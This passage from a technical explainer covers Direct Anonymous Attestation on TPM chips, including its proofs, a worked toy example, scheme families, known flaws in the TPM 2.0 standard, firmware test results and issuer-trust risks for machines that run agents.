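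- The chip returns the response s = r + v·f, reduced modulo p.

The signature contains v and s but not b^r, which the verifier recovers as b^s · d^(−v). The verifier then repeats the hash and accepts only if the result is v. The hash includes the message, so changing the message produces a different challenge and the check fails. TPMs add v·f to the random number, whereas Camenisch's description subtracts it, but this does not affect security.

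The verifier must also reject any signature in which a is the group's identity element, which plays the same role as the number 1 in multiplication. Without this check, anyone could forge a signature without a credential by sending the identity for all four points. Both pairing equations would reduce to 1 = 1, and the proof would succeed with any value of f, because the identity raised to any power is still the identity. Chen and colleagues give a related warning that every received point must belong to the correct group, since anonymity and linkability can otherwise fail.

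Finally, if the verifier has a list of stolen secrets, it tests whether any of them turns b into d.

### Adding a pseudonym

In one sense each signature already contains a pseudonym, because d is b raised to the chip's secret. But b changes at random every time, so nobody can use d to recognise a returning machine. For linkable signatures, the two sides agree on a basename. Everyone hashes it to a point J, and the chip computes

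K = J^f, where J = H(basename)

K is the pseudonym. The chip also has to prove that K contains the f in its credential, or a cheat could invent a new pseudonym for every visit. It computes two commitments, b^r and J^r, from the same random number r, includes both in the hash, and answers the challenge with a single response. As in Schnorr's basic proof, answers to two different challenges with the same r would reveal the secret. Camenisch shows that recovering the secret this way gives the same number for both equations, so d and K must contain the same f.

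An agent that wants a fresh identity can use a new random basename for each signature. If its credential relies on the LRSW security assumption, like the one described above, it can instead leave out K and K's half of the proof. The FIDO Alliance leaves out K altogether because its login devices create a separate key for every service, and a pseudonym that worked across services would undermine this separation. A service that insists on a fixed basename must also check that J is the hash of that basename.

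### A toy example

A example with small numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It multiplies whole numbers modulo 23, which means dividing each product by 23 and keeping the remainder. The powers of 2 take eleven different values before they repeat, so they form a group of order 11, and exponents can be reduced modulo 11.

Let g = 2, and let the chip's secret be f = 7. Its public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13.

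Suppose one service's basename hashes to 3 and another's hashes to 4. The chip's pseudonym is 3^7 mod 23 = 2 at the first service and 4^7 mod 23 = 8 at the second. If the agent returns to the first service under the same basename, its pseudonym will again be 2.

The chip now has to prove that the public key 13 and the pseudonym 2 contain the same secret. It picks r = 5 and computes the commitments 2^5 and 3^5, which leave 9 and 13. (The second matches the public key only by coincidence.) Suppose the hash gives a challenge of 3. The response is

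s = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4 modulo 11

The verifier doesn't know 5 or 7, but it can check the response against both bases:

- For base 2, the response gives 2^4 = 16. The commitment times the public key cubed is 9 × 13^3, which also leaves 16.
- For base 3, the response gives 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12. The commitment times the pseudonym cubed is 13 × 2^3 = 104, which also leaves 12.

Both equations hold because the response, r + 3f, combines the two numbers the chip kept hidden. Raising the base to that power gives the commitment times the cube of the public value.

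If the chip had falsely given 8 as its pseudonym for base 3, the right-hand side would have been 13 × 8^3, which leaves 9. That doesn't match 12, so the verifier would have rejected the proof.

The chip must never use r twice, because anyone who sees its responses to two different challenges could then calculate its secret key. Suppose the chip in this example answers another challenge, 5, with the same r. The new response is 5 + 5 × 7 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11. The responses differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so twice the secret key must equal 3 modulo 11. The only possibility is 7.

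With base 4, the issuer could instead compute the pseudonym without knowing f and recognise the machine. Since 4 is 2 squared, the pseudonym is the square of the public key, which the issuer saw at enrolment, and 13^2 = 169 does leave a remainder of 8. Real schemes avoid this by hashing the basename to a point without anyone knowing what power of g₁ it is.

The credential works in the same group. Let the issuer's secrets be x = 5 and y = 2, and let a = 8. Then b is 8^2, which leaves 18, and d is 18^7, which leaves 6. Since a × d is 48, which leaves 2, c is 2^5, which leaves 9. If the host picks z = 3, it cubes all four points and turns (a, b, c, d) = (8, 18, 9, 6) into (6, 13, 16, 9). The new points still satisfy the same relations, because 6^2 leaves 13, and 6 × 9 leaves 8, whose fifth power leaves 16. This small group has no pairing, so checking these relations requires x and y. On a suitable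 elliptic curve, anyone can make the same checks with only X and Y.

A group this small offers no security, since an attacker can find f by trying eleven values. Even the smaller of the two curves that TPM 2.0 defines for DAA has about 10^77 elements.

### The TPM commands

Camenisch and colleagues describe the TPM's part of DAA as a small core protocol, essentially Schnorr's proof, which the host extends into a full signature. The TPM never computes pairings. The host computes them only when it checks a new credential, and verifiers compute them for every signature.

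There are four main commands, which I simplify slightly here by leaving out access control and key storage.

- **Create** makes the secret f and returns the matching public key. The host calls it once, before enrolment.
- **Commit** takes the randomised point b and, if the service wants a pseudonym, the basename. The chip picks r and returns b^r, J^r and the pseudonym K. It keeps r and gives the host a reference number for it.
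- **Hash** takes the message and the commitments. The chip hashes them and marks the result as safe to sign, unless the message imitates one of the chip's own reports.
- **Sign** takes a hash marked as safe and the reference number. The chip returns s = r + v·f, and the revised interface that Camenisch and colleagues propose has it delete r so that nobody can request a second answer.

The host does everything else. It stores the credential, randomises the four points before Commit, passes values between the commands and assembles the signature. During Commit, the chip computes one exponentiation, b^r, and a pseudonym adds two more, J^r and K.

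Current versions also mix a random number, or nonce, into the challenge before the chip computes s. This repairs a gap in the security proof and adds one more number to the signature. The change complicated the vehicle prototype described in *Direct Anonymous Attestation in the Wild* (Casey, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Its TPMs followed different revisions of the standard and produced different DAA signatures, so the software had to handle both. An operator with a mixed fleet of servers should expect the same problem. The signature format may also leak information, since a signature in the older format can only have come from an older chip.

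Anyone who wants to experiment without a TPM can use Xaptum's open-source C library, which implements the LRSW scheme for issuers, members and verifiers, with optional basenames.

### Signing a quote or certifying a key

*Direct Anonymous Attestation with Optimal TPM Signing Efficiency* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists three main uses for a DAA signature: quoting the measurement registers, certifying another key and signing a message. An agent could attest its machine with either a direct quote or a certified key.

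In a direct quote, the DAA key replaces the ordinary attestation key and signs the register values and the challenge. One signature covers both the hardware and the measurements, and the signed report can also include a hash of the connection's public key. Quotes signed under fresh basenames remain unlinkable.

Alternatively, the chip can create an ordinary attestation key and use DAA once, to certify that this key is inside an enrolled TPM. This replaces the privacy CA. The chip then signs its quotes with the new key, using a faster, standard algorithm. The verifier must check that the certificate has the marker of a genuine TPM report and that the key can't leave the chip. The certificate doesn't cover the model or any other software, so the service still needs a quote signed with the certified key.

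In the FIDO Alliance's version, the DAA signature also covers the service's identifier, so a dishonest service can't take a certificate made for it and present it to a different service as its own.

Casey and colleagues used certified keys so that vehicles could sign messages to each other without revealing which car sent them. With an Infineon TPM 2.0, creating and certifying a key took about 420 milliseconds, and signing a message with it took 80 milliseconds. A receiver needed 200 milliseconds to verify the key and 10 milliseconds to verify each message. Checking fifty messages therefore takes 0.7 seconds if they share a key, and about 10 seconds if each uses a new one.

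The saving reduces privacy, because services can link visits that use the same certified key, just as they could with a reused key from a privacy CA. Changing the basename doesn't prevent this, because it affects only the DAA signature on the certificate, not the public key. A deployer that wants unlinkable visits needs a new key for each visit and should delete the old one afterwards. Reusing a key within a single session does little harm, because the service can already tell that the requests belong together.

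### Three families of DAA

The original 2004 scheme uses RSA arithmetic, which operates on remainders modulo a large product of two primes. The elliptic-curve schemes fall into two families, each named after the assumption under which its credentials are hard to forge. TPM 1.2 supports only the RSA scheme, while the generic commands of TPM 2.0 support both elliptic-curve families.

**The original RSA-based scheme** relies on the strong RSA assumption, which assumes that an attacker given a large modulus and a random number can't find any root of that number, even when free to choose which root. Camenisch explains that the prover doesn't know the order of the group, because knowing it would reveal the modulus's prime factors. The prover therefore can't reduce its responses to a fixed size, as the chip did modulo 11 in the toy example, and has to hide its secrets under much longer random numbers.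 One of these is 2,776 bits long in the parameters Chen and colleagues tested.

**The LRSW family** includes the scheme with a, b, c and d. It relies on an assumption named after Lysyanskaya, Rivest, Sahai and Wolf, which is that someone who has obtained valid credentials for as many secrets as they like still can't make one for a new secret. One possible objection is that this comes close to assuming the credential is secure. *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation and a Concrete Scheme* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) presents an early pairing-based scheme built on the assumption, with much shorter keys and signatures than the original DAA scheme. The enrolment method of Camenisch and colleagues requires a slightly stronger form, in which the attacker sees a and b before choosing the secret. They prove that this form holds against attackers who use only the general operations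 of a group, but the proof doesn't rule out attacks that exploit a particular curve.

**The q-SDH family** relies on the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption. An attacker receives g₁ raised to the powers x, x², x³ and so on up to some limit q, and must produce a number w together with g₁^(1/(x + w)). This is a fixed puzzle that doesn't involve an issuer answering requests, so it is easier to study than LRSW. The issuer has one secret, x, and computes a single point from the chip's public value Q and any attributes:

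A = (g₁ · h₀^u · Q · h₁^(attribute 1) · h₂^(attribute 2) · …)^(1/(x + w))

Here u and w are random numbers that go to the host with A, and the h values are public points. To disguise this credential, the host has to blind A and prove several more facts about the hidden numbers, instead of just raising everything to one power, which makes the signature longer. However, adding attributes takes little extra work, and each hidden one adds only one number to the signature. Camenisch and colleagues recommend this family whenever a credential needs attributes, because adding them to the LRSW scheme makes that scheme much less efficient. An agent that has to reveal its processor type but hide its firmware version would therefore probably be better off with q-SDH.

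The anonymity of all three depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption or a closely related one. Roughly, the assumption is that an observer who sees two bases and two results can't tell whether the same secret exponent produced both.

#### Signature size

In the FIDO Alliance's format, a point on a 256-bit curve takes 65 bytes and a number takes 32. FIDO's LRSW signature has four points and three numbers, for a total of 356 bytes, or 421 with a pseudonym, which adds a fifth point. The q-SDH signature of Camenisch and colleagues, with a pseudonym and no hidden attributes, has four points and seven numbers, which would take 484 bytes in the same format. In the original RSA scheme, the pseudonym and the response to that 2,776-bit number alone take about 550 bytes, more than either complete elliptic-curve signature.

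An agent on an ordinary internet connection can handle any of these sizes. Size could become a problem if designers need protection against quantum computers, which would break all three families. *A Framework for Efficient Lattice-Based DAA* (Chen, El Kassem and colleagues, 2019) presents a lattice scheme with signatures of about 2 megabytes, more than 5,000 times the size of FIDO's. Even that was at least a hundredfold improvement on earlier post-quantum schemes.

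#### Signing time

Chen and colleagues compared the original RSA scheme with their elliptic-curve LRSW scheme on a simulated 33 MHz chip. The chip's share of signing took about 33.5 seconds with RSA and 3.34 seconds with LRSW. Its share of joining took 73 seconds with RSA and 3.9 seconds with LRSW. Verification time on a desktop processor fell from about 180 milliseconds to 47, partly because they combined four pairings into one calculation. The simulation overstates the absolute times, and probably the gap as well, because real TPMs have dedicated hardware for RSA arithmetic.

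Later designs cut the chip's work further. Brickell and Li (2010), in *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources*, reported that their q-SDH scheme was about five times as efficient on the TPM as one Chen had proposed a month earlier in *A DAA Scheme Requiring Less TPM Resources* (2010). Yang and colleagues reduced the chip's work to a single exponentiation, with or without a pseudonym, which the chip can do before the message arrives. On an Infineon TPM 2.0 with a laptop as host, a complete signature took about 144 milliseconds, or 65 with the exponentiation done in advance. Their scheme is about twice as fast as the earlier ones that TPM 2.0 supports, which suggests that those take nearly 300 milliseconds.

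| Family | Main assumptions | Signature size | Measured signing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA original | Strong RSA, DDH | More than 550 bytes | 33.5 s for the chip's share, simulated |
| LRSW | LRSW, DDH | 356 bytes, or 421 with a pseudonym | 3.34 s for the chip's share, simulated |
| q-SDH | q-SDH, DDH | 484 bytes with a pseudonym | 144 ms in total on a real TPM 2.0, in the version by Yang and colleagues |

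For comparison, Gunupudi and Tate (2010), in *Timing-Accurate TPM Simulation for What-If Explorations in Trusted Computing*, timed ordinary, identifiable quotes on four real TPM 1.2 chips at between 0.34 and 0.80 seconds. Anonymous signing on a newer chip, at 144 milliseconds, is faster than ordinary signing was on those chips, and that delay when an agent connects would matter little to most services. Throughput may matter more, because at that speed a chip can produce only about seven signatures a second. A server that runs hundreds of agents should therefore attest once per connection rather than once per request.

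The figures from real chips are for the TPM's 256-bit pairing curve. The FIDO Alliance rates this curve at about 96 bits of security, meaning an attack would take around 2^96 steps, and advises against using it any longer. The standard also defines a 638-bit curve, but its signatures would be 884 bytes instead of 356 and would take longer to produce. Casey and colleagues found in 2019 that TPMs didn't implement the larger curve, and the datasheet for Infineon's *SLB 9672 TPM 2.0* (2024) still lists the 256-bit curve as the chip's only curve suitable for pairings.

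## Flaws in the standards and their repairs

Researchers found faults in the TPM 2.0 commands for DAA soon after the standard appeared, and Camenisch and colleagues described them in 2017. The published proof of unforgeability contains an error. A host can also use the commands to learn more about the chip's secret than it should, which weakens the key and lets an intruder recognise old signatures. The Trusted Computing Group adopted one of the proposed repairs, but it gave tampered chips a new way to reveal their identity. Implementers therefore can't rely on "TPM 2.0" on a datasheet and have to check what a particular chip does.

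### An error in the unforgeability proof

The Hash and Sign commands are supposed to prevent a host from signing a message that the chip hasn't approved. Chen and Li published a proof in 2013 that they do, but Xi and colleagues pointed out a year later that the proof is wrong.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a program acting as a corrupt host can forge signatures. One could then connect the program to a fake chip that doesn't know the secret f and use the resulting forgery to compute f, which should be infeasible. To answer convincingly without f, the fake chip picks the challenge v and the response s first, then computes commitments that fit them. It must also make the hash of the message and commitments equal v. It can do this because the proof treats the hash function as a table of random values that the fake chip fills in as it goes.

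The fake chip has to choose v when the host calls Commit, but the host can then call Hash on a thousand messages with the same commitments and decide later which one to sign. The fake chip can plant v under only one of them, so it succeeds one time in a thousand. Camenisch and colleagues conclude that a proof seems impossible for the original commands, though they don't describe an actual forgery.

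Xi and colleagues proposed a small change. When the chip signs, it picks a fresh random nonce and hashes it with v to get a new challenge for its response. The fake chip can now wait until the host has chosen a message before it plants anything, so the proof works.

### The Diffie-Hellman oracle

A host can use Commit and Sign to raise any point it likes to the power of the chip's secret. Cryptographers call a device that does this a static Diffie-Hellman oracle, and Acar and colleagues pointed it out in TPM 2.0. The host gives Commit a point P of its choice and gets back P^r. It then has the chip sign something harmless and receives s = r + v·f. It knows v, so it can compute

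(P^s / P^r)^(1/v) = (P^(v·f))^(1/v) = P^f

In the toy example, the secret is 7, and the chip answers a challenge of 3 with a response of 4. If the host chose P = 3, Commit gave it 13. The host computes 3^4, which is 12 modulo 23, and divides by 13 to get 8, since 13 × 8 is also 12 modulo 23. It then takes the cube root by raising 8 to the power 4, because 3 × 4 is 1 modulo 11. The host gets 2, which is 3^7 modulo 23, without learning the secret. The added nonce doesn't prevent this, because the chip reveals the nonce and the host can work out the new challenge from it.

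The host can also feed P^f back in to get P^(f²), then P^(f³), and so on. Work by Brown and Gallant and by Cheon shows that a long sequence of such powers makes f easier to find. Camenisch and colleagues write that the oracle can reduce security by a third on the Barreto-Naehrig curves that TPM 2.0 uses for DAA. A 256-bit curve that should offer 128 bits of security would offer only 85.

That figure is a worst case. A longer sequence shortens the final calculation, but each new term requires another signature from the chip, and the two balance at about 2^85 signatures and 2^85 steps. A chip that signs seven times a second produces about 2^28 signatures in a year, which would reduce the attack from 2^128 steps to about 2^114 at best.

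The loss of forward anonymity is more serious in practice, because exploiting it takes only one query per signature. Every DAA signature of the kind described above contains a point b and the value d = b^f. An intruder who takes over an agent's server can use the chip to compute b^f for each stored b and compare the result with d. If they match, this machine made the signature. At seven queries a second, the intruder could test a thousand old signatures in under three minutes, even if the agent never used a basename.

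### A hidden channel in the chip's nonce

The chip alone chooses the nonce that repairs the proof, and the nonce appears in the finished signature. An honest chip picks it at random, but a tampered chip could use its serial number instead, encrypted so that only whoever tampered with the chip can read it. Nobody else could tell the result from a random number. On a 256-bit curve the nonce is as long as the secret f, so a single signature could leak practically all of f. The host can't replace the nonce, because the chip has already hashed it into the challenge and the signature would no longer verify.

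A tampered chip could leak its secret f even without the nonce. If the chip takes r from a list that an accomplice also holds, the accomplice can solve s = r + v·f for f. A host can defend itself against this by adding its own random number to the response, but with the nonce in place, even a host that does this loses its anonymity.

Camenisch and colleagues therefore have the chip and host choose the nonce together:

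1. During Commit, the chip picks its nonce and gives the host only a hash of it, which fixes the choice.
2. The host picks its own nonce and sends it with the Sign command.
3. The chip combines the two with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the bits differ, and hashes the result into the challenge.
4. The chip reveals its nonce, and the host checks it against the earlier hash.

Suppose a tampered chip is built to send 1011 and commits to it. The host happens to pick 0110, so the signature contains 1101. The chip couldn't have prepared for this, because it committed before it received the host's choice.

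The host also adds its own share to the secret and its own random number to r, so a predictable r no longer reveals anything useful. The verifier still receives a single response and doesn't need to know that two parties produced it.

Camenisch and colleagues prove that a completed signature leaks nothing even if the chip is corrupt, but the chip can still abort before completing one. It receives the combined nonce before it responds, so a corrupt chip could keep aborting until the nonce ends in chosen bits. A host should therefore treat repeated unexplained failures as a warning and not just retry.

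### Closing the oracle

An earlier proposal had the host prove that it already knew P^f before the chip would accept P. The chip's response would then leak nothing new to the host, but the chip would have to check the proof and record which points it had cleared. TPMs have very little storage and keep most keys outside the chip in encrypted form, so recording the points would have required a new type of stored object. The proposal also ruled out signature-based revocation, in which a device proves that it didn't make any signature on a ban list. The host would have to clear the points in those signatures first, and it can't do that for signatures from other machines.

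The 2017 repair is simpler. Commit takes a string instead of a point, and the chip hashes the string to a point. The host can't choose where the hash lands, so it can't feed an earlier result back in or test the b from an old signature. If the host gives no string, the chip uses its fixed starting point, and the result is the chip's public key, which the host already knows. TPM 2.0 already treated the pseudonym's basename this way.

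Hashing was a problem for the LRSW schemes because the issuer computed b from a and its own secret, and a point computed that way can't also be the hash of a known string. Camenisch and colleagues solved this by starting with b and computing a from it, the enrolment order the FIDO Alliance uses. They also changed the ban lists to contain basenames instead of arbitrary points.

### What the standard and the chips contain

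In 2017, Camenisch and colleagues reported that the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of their changes and was reviewing the rest. The repair appears to be partial. In the signing procedure given in the group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026), which corrects revision 1.16 of the standard from 2014, the chip alone picks the nonce and returns it in the signature. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula of the same form for chips that follow revision 1.36 or later. However, the host still supplies a point on the curve, according to *tpm2_commit(1)*, the manual page for a common command-line tool in tpm2-tools. So the proof of unforgeability now works, but the hidden channel and the oracle seem to remain.

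By mid-2023, Svenda and colleagues had collected data from 78 firmware versions by six vendors. For 45 of these versions, they gathered at least 1,000 key pairs and signatures for each supported combination of curve and algorithm. They found that the revision a chip reports is a poor guide to the signatures it makes.

| Firmware | What Svenda and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Intel 303.12.0.0 | Uses the newer DAA formula but claims only revision 1.16; signing time depends on r |
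| Infineon 7.63.13.6400 and 5.63.16.6400 | Use the newer formula but claim only revision 1.16 |
| Nuvoton 7.2.1.0 and 7.2.2.0 | DAA signatures fit no published revision |
| Nuvoton 7.2.3.1 | No longer supports DAA |
| Nuvoton 1.3.0.1, 1.3.1.0 and 1.3.2.8 | Signing time depends on r |
| STMicroelectronics 71.12.17568.4100 | Signing time depends on r |
| Microsoft Pluton 6.3.1.603 | Lists the DAA algorithm but lacks the 256-bit pairing curve |

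The Nuvoton signatures may follow revision 1.35, which Svenda and colleagues couldn't find in print. A verifier that implements only the published formulas would reject these signatures as forgeries.

An implementer should first query the chip for its supported algorithms, commands and curves, because DAA needs the ECDAA algorithm, the Commit command and a pairing curve. In the sample, 89% of firmware supported the algorithm, 97% the command and 87% the 256-bit curve. The Trusted Computing Group's profile for PCs no longer requires all three, so buyers can't assume that newer chips will have them.

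The chip also reports a year and a day of the year. The Trusted Computing Group requires these to match the date of the latest errata the chip implements, and the vendor to have implemented everything up to that date. A revision 1.16 chip with every correction would report day 32 of 2026. The mismatches in the table still make it worth verifying some test signatures with both the old and the new formula.

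The implementer should time those signatures too. If signing is faster when r begins with zeros, anyone who can measure the time learns something about r, and enough measurements can reveal the key. Svenda and colleagues published their testing tool under an open licence, and it takes between tens of minutes and ten hours per chip. Security certification is not a substitute for testing, because one of the Nuvoton versions with unrecognisable DAA signatures, 7.2.2.0, was certified. The public certification documents that Svenda and colleagues inspected also didn't explain changes to the cryptographic code.

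The 2026 errata list two more faults in the reference code that matter here:

- The command that opens an encrypted enrolment credential didn't check whether the host had pointed it at a real key or at an unfinished hash calculation. The command that certifies another key had the same fault. An issuer can test for the repair by encrypting the credential under the label "IDENTITY2" instead of "IDENTITY", which a repaired chip may support. If the chip opens it, the firmware has the fix. A failure is inconclusive, because support for the label is optional.
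- Signed reports contain the firmware version and counts of the chip's resets and restarts. The chip is supposed to disguise these when privacy requires it, but the disguise could fail for certain keys that the host loaded from outside. An issuer avoids this by accepting only DAA keys that the chip generated itself.

### Protection against tampered hardware

Since the TPM standard still lets the chip choose the nonce, a deployer who distrusts the chip needs a different scheme. Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2017) found that no DAA protocol standardised or proposed until then preserved privacy if the TPM was subverted. They also noted that a user can hardly tell whether a chip is honest, because it is hardware.

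*Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, by Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, addresses the same problem in Intel's EPID scheme, where hardware could use its signatures to leak identifying information or the signing key. Their scheme places a "sanitiser" between the chip and the outside world. The sanitiser re-randomises everything the chip sends during enrolment and signing, which destroys any hidden message but keeps the signature valid.

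Unlike a host that holds a share of the key, the sanitiser has no secrets, so an intruder who reads its memory gains nothing that helps to forge signatures. Several sanitisers can work in a row, and only one needs good randomness. For example, a deployer on a rented server could run one inside a confidential virtual machine and another on its own network.

A sanitiser protects the deployer from the chip but does not protect the verifier, since a tampered chip can still sign false measurements. It also works only with a chip that produces signatures it can sanitise. ECDAA is the only anonymous scheme that tpm2-tools lists for TPMs, so a designer can't add a sanitiser to an existing TPM.

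### Mechanism 6 and what it means for EPID

ISO/IEC 20008-2 is an international standard that specifies several anonymous signature schemes, which it calls mechanisms. *Proper Usage of the Group Signature Scheme in ISO/IEC 20008-2* (Ishida, Sakai and colleagues, 2019) shows that Mechanism 6, a plain group signature with no extra functions, doesn't meet the usual definition of anonymity, by Bellare, Shi and Zhang. That definition separates the issuer, which enrols members, from the opener, which can identify signers, and requires signatures to stay anonymous even if the issuer is dishonest. Mechanism 6 signatures stay anonymous only if the issuer takes no part in the attack. The paper also gives a simple patch.

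ISO/IEC (2021) responded with an amendment that limits Mechanism 6 to systems where the same entity issues memberships and opens signatures. The amendment also warns that a malicious issuer can put anonymity at risk. The restriction makes sense for ordinary group signatures, since an issuer that is also the opener can identify every signer anyway. It doesn't help an agent's deployer, who chose DAA because nobody should have that power.

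It is less clear whether the result affects EPID. Ishida and colleagues write that EPID is in practice derived from Mechanism 6. Camenisch and colleagues attribute EPID to Brickell and Li and say that a scheme by the same two researchers became Mechanism 3. A derived scheme may not have the same flaw, so the result doesn't show that Intel could identify the machines behind EPID signatures, but it does mean that EPID's link to an ISO standard is not evidence of privacy against Intel as issuer. The result gives no reason for concern about a service acting alone. A deployer who fears that the issuer and a service will pool their records should ask for a proof that covers a dishonest issuer and applies to the exact version in use.

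For the same reason, "complies with ISO/IEC 20008-2" is too vague for a procurement document, and the buyer should name the mechanism and any amendments. A second amendment added Mechanisms 8 and 9 (ISO/IEC, 2023), and the committee confirmed the original text (ISO/IEC, 2013) as current in October 2024.

### How long the signatures will last

Camenisch and colleagues started from 128 bits of security for the 256-bit curve, which now looks too high. The FIDO Alliance estimates 96 bits because attackers can use the pairing to turn a discrete logarithm problem on the curve into one in a finite field, where faster methods exist. Such an attack takes about 2^96 steps, far fewer than the 2^114 that remain after a year of oracle queries, so in practice the curve is a bigger weakness than the oracle.

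The issuer's key is the most attractive target because it uses the same curve and there is only one. Someone who computed x and y from the group public key could make credentials for any number of chips that don't exist. An issuer can limit the damage by replacing its key every few years, but every device must then enrol again.

A large quantum computer would break the scheme. *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID*, by EL Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues, gives this as the reason to replace the elliptic-curve EPID that Intel deployed. Forgery would be a problem only from then on, and verifiers could respond by rejecting elliptic-curve signatures, but signatures already made would also lose their anonymity. Each one contains b and b^f, from which a quantum computer could find f. Anyone with an archive of signatures could then sort them by machine, and an issuer that had kept its enrolment records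 could match each machine to its chip. A deployer who needs to keep an agent's visits unlinkable for decades should not rely on any current elliptic-curve scheme.

TPMs are starting to support post-quantum cryptography, but not for anonymous signatures. Milburn (2026), in *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats*, reports that version 185 of the specification adds ML-KEM, which establishes shared encryption keys, and ML-DSA, an ordinary signature scheme in which each signer's public key identifies it. According to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims*, a TPM counts as ready for post-quantum cryptography if it implements version 1.07 of the PC profile. A TPM could meet that requirement and still depend on elliptic curves for DAA.

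Researchers have built post-quantum replacements from lattices and from hash functions. Signatures in the lattice scheme by Chen, El Kassem and colleagues are 2 megabytes each, so a service that accepts 10,000 agent connections a day would receive about 20 gigabytes of signatures. Hash functions require less trust in new mathematical assumptions, but they lack the algebra that makes Schnorr's proof so short. The signer instead has to prove in zero knowledge that it computed an entire hash correctly.

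Until these schemes shrink, the practical post-quantum option may be the old privacy CA, which would certify a new ML-DSA key for each service. ML-DSA signatures take only a few kilobytes and contain nothing a quantum computer could use to link one key to another, but the deployer would again have to trust the CA with records that link its keys.

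## Choosing an issuer and limiting the trust placed in it

A DAA issuer can't follow a machine from service to service as a privacy CA can, but services and deployers still have to trust it. A service relies on the issuer for soundness, meaning that every credential belongs to a genuine chip. A deployer relies on it for privacy, meaning that the issuer learns nothing from the machine's later signatures. An issuer that checks chips carefully may still be able to recognise each one later.

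### Credentials for chips that don't exist

An issuer can deceive a service without approved hardware by picking a secret f on an ordinary computer, signing it with its own keys and producing signatures that pass every check. If attestation identified the chip, the service could trace a suspicious quote to an endorsement certificate and ask the manufacturer about it. With DAA, the service can't distinguish the fake from the group's other anonymous members.

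A dishonest issuer can also defeat linking by giving an attacker a new credential for every signature, so that no two signatures link (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015, *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*). A service that allows each machine 100 requests a day could not enforce that limit against the attacker, because each request would appear to come from a new machine.

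Counting pseudonyms is a crude test for fake machines. Suppose an issuer reports 10,000 enrolled machines, and a service that requires a fixed basename sees 12,000 pseudonyms. At least 2,000 of them must come from fakes or from machines that enrolled again with a new secret. The test won't detect fakes if the number of pseudonyms stays below the reported total.

A chip maker can cheat in a similar way by certifying endorsement keys for chips it never made. Any service that accepts a maker's hardware already trusts the maker not to do this. Choosing anyone other than the chip maker as issuer therefore adds another party who can forge credentials.

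### What the privacy promise depends on

Randomising a credential stops the issuer from recognising it later, but privacy also depends on what happened at enrolment:

- The issuer must use the same public key for a large group of machines.
- The chip must choose its own secret, and nobody else may have a copy.
- The credential must not contain a hidden mark that survives randomisation.
- The issuer must not have seen a pseudonym that the machine will use again at a service.

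A deployer can test some of these conditions but has to take others on trust.

### A separate public key for each machine

Leung, Chen and Mitchell, in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, examine an attack that Rudolph published in 2007. The attack exploits the two levels of key that an issuer has in the TPM 1.2 design. A certification authority vouches for the issuer's long-term key, and the issuer uses that key to certify the short-term keys with which it makes credentials. Each chip derives its secret from the long-term key, so the issuer can replace a short-term key without chips having to change their secrets. But the design does not limit how many short-term keys the issuer can create.

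1. When a machine enrols, the issuer creates a short-term key for that machine alone and records it next to the machine's endorsement key.
2. The machine checks that the long-term key certifies the new one, finds nothing wrong and accepts the credential.
3. The machine later signs for a service that colludes with the issuer. The service needs the right public key to verify the signature, so the machine sends it along.
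4. The service passes the public key to the issuer, which looks up the machine.

The signature itself reveals nothing beyond membership of the group, but the group has only one member.

Leung and colleagues doubt that an issuer could do this to everyone. Each new RSA-based key requires at least 160 modular exponentiations. A service that fetches keys from a directory rather than from the machine would also have to try them one by one. Trying a million keys could take 13 hours at the 47 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured for one verification.

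Neither obstacle gives an agent on a TPM 2.0 much protection. Creating an elliptic-curve issuer key takes two exponentiations and a short proof, and the verifier may not have to search. In EPID, for example, Intel says the service sends the verifier a group ID with each signature.

An issuer that tracked everyone would still be easy to detect, because any honest verifier that logs the keys it receives would see thousands from the same issuer. Tracking a single deployer is much harder to spot, since the issuer needs only two keys, one for the target and one for everybody else. Leung and colleagues note that an honest verifier might become suspicious if it sees one key far less often than another, especially if fixed basenames let it count the machines using each key.

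The simplest countermeasure is for deployers to compare keys. If the issuer has singled out one machine, that machine's key will differ from any other honest machine's, so its deployer can detect the targeting with one comparison. Deployers of other machines will almost never notice, so a worried deployer should compare keys itself rather than rely on others to warn it.

Groups can also become too small by accident. An issuer that replaces its key every quarter and keeps a separate key for each chip model might end up with a dozen machines under one key. Birkholz and colleagues set no minimum size and leave the definition of a group open.

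### Secrets that the issuer generated

Intel's *Preparing a Device*, a guide for manufacturers that build EPID into their products, describes two ways to give a device its key. In bulk provisioning, typically done during manufacturing, the issuer generates complete private keys, including the secret f, and the manufacturer burns one into each device. In dynamic provisioning, the device generates f and runs a blind join, which lets the issuer complete the credential without learning f.

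An issuer that keeps the secrets it generated can identify which machine produced any signature. It only has to run the test that verifiers use to detect stolen secrets, using a list of every machine's secret.

Suppose the issuer in the toy example generated the secrets 3, 7 and 9 for three chips. The randomised credential contained b = 13 and d = 9. The issuer raises b to each secret modulo 23 and checks which result equals d. Modulo 23, 13^3 is 12, 13^7 is 9 and 13^9 is 3, so the signature came from the chip with the secret 7.

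An issuer that keeps a list of machines' secrets could identify which machine made a signature by testing each secret against it. At 10,000 exponentiations a second, it could search a million secrets in under two minutes. Randomising the credential or using a fresh basename doesn't prevent this. The issuer could also sign as any machine on the list. The manufacturer handles the same secrets during bulk provisioning, so a deployer has to trust both companies to delete them.

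EPID's designers wanted to rule this out. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) requires that the issuer know none of the members' private keys and hold no database of them. Their technical paper, *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing*, describes it as an important feature that only the platform knows its private key. Bulk provisioning can meet this requirement only after everyone else has destroyed their copies of the key, and Intel's guide doesn't list deletion among the steps. A deployer can't check whether Intel kept the keys, though the omission isn't evidence that it did.

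#### The encrypted backup in SGX

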